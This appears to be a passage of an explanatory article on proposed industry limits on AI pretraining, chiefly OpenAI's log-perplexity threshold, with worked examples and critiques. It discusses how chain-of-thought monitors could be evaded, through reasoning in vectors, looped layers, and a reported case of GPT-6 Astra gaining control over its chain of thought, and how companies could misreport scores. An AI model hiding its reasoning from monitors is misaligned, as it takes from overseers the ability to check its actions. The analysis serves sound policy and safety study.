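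It is still reasonable to suspect Anthropic's motives. The company had raised $81 billion in a public share offering 11 days before the essay appeared, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. The rise does suggest that investors did not regard six weeks as a great loss. The proposals could easily make AI safer and also profit Anthropic.

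An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by six to twelve months at most, and he supports further restrictions on chip exports to preserve that lead. A 90-day wait could use up a sizeable part of a six-month lead, but the calculation above suggests the loss would be less than the full 90 days unless AI were already doing nearly all the research.

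### The position in early December

At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic still planned to start pretraining in January and was still holding back new frontier models from general release. No model had yet publicly gone through the 14-day wait. Amodei's speed limit had no bill or sponsor in Congress. OpenAI had released newer models since September, but Webtekno reported that it was unclear whether the pause in training and testing its most capable models had ended. OpenAI had also begun to argue for limits that would apply to all developers.

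## A proposed common limit on pretraining

In September 2026 OpenAI called for common measurements of AI progress in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a level of capability and stay below it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. They would judge capability partly by a common measurement, log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

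### Log-perplexity

To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take held-out text, meaning text that they kept out of the training data. They record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to this power. Suppose a program contains the line "total = 0", which has three tokens.

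| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The last column averages about 0.77, so the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot. If the model had given "total" a probability of only 0.01, the log-perplexity would have been 1.84 and the perplexity 6.3.

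Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI calculates its main figures on a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, which researchers normally use for this measure. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* defines perplexity with powers of 2 instead, which would make a score of 0.76 equal to a perplexity of 1.69.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
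|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain of thought |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | New "transformative capabilities", which he cannot yet name |

Small differences per token add up over a passage. Across 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does (e^23, since the scores differ by 0.23 per token).

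### Why Pachocki prefers this measure

Pachocki thinks that most of a model's general ability comes from pretraining, and that later methods such as reinforcement learning mainly bring out abilities the model already has. If he is right, a measure of pretraining should reveal progress that tests of particular skills miss.

Benchmarks also go out of date. By the time of GPT-4, models had almost reached the top scores on the tests that researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most modern tests would be far too hard for those older models. In contrast, developers can measure prediction on the same text for many years.

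In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, an employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power, which misses gains from better training methods. GPT-5 is an example of the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain it than to pretrain its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

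But perplexity would have missed much of the same progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 is at nearly the same level as GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although it came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve sharply again only with GPT-5.3.

### AI that improves pretraining

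Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that in September Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and predicted that laboratories would slow down voluntarily. His November essay gives a more specific reason for haste, which is that AI may soon find much better ways to pretrain AI.

Pachocki bases this on what happened in mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had tested its models on open problems. When it moved to the model at about 0.76, solutions to questions that its researchers had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks research on pretraining could change as suddenly, perhaps as early as 2027, because the field has often missed simple ideas for years. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

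Pachocki notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, which weakens the comparison between them. Mathematicians can check a proof without a large computer, but someone has to run a new training method to test it, and small trials can mislead, as MiniMax found. A model could therefore propose a hundred improvements in a day, but finding out which ones work could still take weeks.

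OpenAI's figures are also weak evidence that this has begun. Its log-perplexity fell steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. He does say that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### A limit without a number

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before passing it, with further limits to follow. His only example of such an achievement is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and how to test the safety cases for them, before anyone uses such a model.

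PYMNTS notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. He does not propose putting the limit just above 0.70, before the abilities he expects, though that would be a natural choice. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

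Log-perplexity has a large practical advantage as a limit because it usually falls smoothly as models grow. A developer can therefore forecast it from small training runs, and can stop a large run partway if the score approaches the limit sooner than expected.

### Comparing laboratories

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure. The first is that developers differ in the data they train and test on, so their scores are hard to compare. Even within OpenAI's series, the code OpenAI now tests on would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

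Differences in how models split text into tokens make the problem worse. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would appear closer to a limit than an OpenAI model that predicts the same text equally well.

Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 300-byte passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 76. One model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120.

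| | Model with 100 tokens | Model with 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Bits per byte | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The second model seems to be well past 0.68, though it predicts no better. Bits per byte avoids this error because it divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that developers might need it to compare their models.

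Microsoft has already made one direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's held-out text, using the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores, because the test consists of the company's internal code. If OpenAI published the code, rivals could train on it and spoil the test. An independent body with its own secret collection of text could avoid both problems, but nobody has yet proposed in detail how it would work.

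A limit would also give companies that want to keep training a reason to report a high log-perplexity, which they normally try to lower. Lambert observes that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary, and a vocabulary change could also raise it. Using bits per byte would prevent this, but a company could still choose a test on which its model does badly.

There are doubts about OpenAI's series of scores too. With GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a new way of splitting text, and some readers worry that the graph doesn't correct for this. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

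### Prediction and ability

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts human writing well also has to predict the mistakes in it.

Pachocki still thinks the score is worth watching because new abilities have appeared as it fell. He accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz questions how much of the link is causal, because OpenAI was improving many other things at the same time. A few models from one company are not enough evidence to settle this. Comparing models with the same log-perplexity but different later training would show how much ability the score leaves out.

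The lowest possible score, or floor, is also unknown. Even a perfect model would score above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a programmer may choose any of several sensible names for a variable. If the floor were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits could allow increasingly large leaps between reviews.

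### Progress outside pretraining

The main weakness of log-perplexity as the basis for a limit is that it doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. Pachocki gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. A developer that reached the limit could stop pretraining and still improve the model through reinforcement learning or by letting it reason for longer.

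Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much this matters by comparing open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture.

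If the leading models gained 10 points a year, models under a fixed limit would therefore still gain about 5. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result applies to the leading closed models, which he thinks is far from certain. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more money and researchers into other methods, so the slowdown could be smaller.

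Halving the speed of progress could still be valuable, because it would double the time to work on monitoring before models reached a given level of ability. But progress after pretraining may itself make models harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra's growing control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning suggests.

Where pretraining ends is also open to dispute. Pachocki notes that newer methods can blur the distinction between phases of training. A company might stop pretraining at a score of 0.71, call training on the next trillion tokens "further training" and never report another score. The rule would also have to cover the model's prediction score after every later stage. However, training a model to answer questions can make it worse at predicting ordinary text, which would make those later scores harder to interpret.

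### A new architecture below the limit

Log-perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens, not on how many layers produced them or whether anyone can follow the reasoning. A new architecture could therefore make a model much harder to monitor without triggering the limit.

Suppose developers agreed on a limit of 0.70, and a company with a model at 0.74 was considering four changes. The figures in the table are invented.

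| Change | New log-perplexity | Effect on monitoring | Would the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data and computation, same architecture | 0.69 | Somewhat harder | Yes |
| Looping some of the layers | 0.73 | Possibly harder | No |
| Reasoning in vectors, added after pretraining | 0.74 | Much harder | No |
| An architecture that predicts better and reasons more legibly | 0.69 | Easier | Yes |

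Reasoning in vectors would escape the limit for the same reason written reasoning does. If training a base model to reason in words leaves the base model's log-perplexity unchanged, so does training it to reason in vectors. The Coconut paper did something like this with GPT-2.

Looping is a closer case because it can improve prediction. Given the savings the SMELT study estimated, a company that adopted looping might reach the limit sooner. But a looped model and an ordinary one could have the same score, and the limit would then apply equally to both, even if people could read the reasoning of only one.

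The last change in the table shows the opposite error. The limit would hold back a design that improved safety, unless developers agreed that its more readable reasoning met the milestone.

Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which could include a monitorability test for every new architecture, whatever its log-perplexity. The test would have to cover the model after reinforcement learning, when shorter or less honest chains of thought may appear. Anthropic's practice of assessing algorithmic advances before using them in training resembles such a test more than a perplexity limit does.

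The milestone raises a similar difficulty, because a successor to chain-of-thought monitors might work on one architecture and fail on the next. Passing the test once should therefore not be enough to permit every later design. Developers would also have to show that the new monitor works on models below the limit, then argue that it would still work on the more capable models above it. That argument would be weakest for the unfamiliar abilities that make Pachocki want a limit.

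### Limits relative to people

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is a limit on how far the intelligence of AI may exceed that of people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

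The second principle is close to Pachocki's plan. Altman and Brockman also want to use perplexity together with other evaluations, and they think the requirements for the first threshold should focus on whether developers can monitor their models. This would make monitorability a condition for passing the threshold, but a less readable architecture could still go unreviewed if its score stayed on the permitted side of the threshold.

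The first principle goes further because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, whatever its intentions. Anews reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, and that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

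Perplexity seems poorly suited to this first principle. Language models probably already predict the next token much better than people can, but people remain better at some other things, so low perplexity does not measure how far a model exceeds human ability. Developers would need to measure how well people understand a system's work, such as by testing whether experts can find mistakes in its plans.

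According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress first, and leaves it to society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should become. InfoCom points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

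### No accepted limit

By early December, no developer had publicly accepted a first limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), published about two days after Pachocki's essay, found no other company that had agreed to his proposal. Microsoft has come closest. Suleyman supported OpenAI's openness and promised to publish Microsoft's pretraining progress on a common test, but did not commit to stopping at any score.

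Anthropic has published no comparable figures. Mowshowitz urged it to do so, though he thinks securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the restricted period following its share offering ends. He writes that Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do but has not named a specific alternative measure. Anthropic's own 14-day wait does not limit how capable a model can be.

Developers that publish their weights would present a separate problem, because they could stay above the agreed log-perplexity and release a model that anyone could then improve. Ivanov's result comes from models with published weights. A rule on pretraining would bind only the original developer, and the people who trained the model further might never have agreed to any limit.

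OpenAI could adopt a limit before its rivals do, but it has not named a score at which it would stop. Its graph already includes an unreleased internal model that is further along than GPT-6.2.
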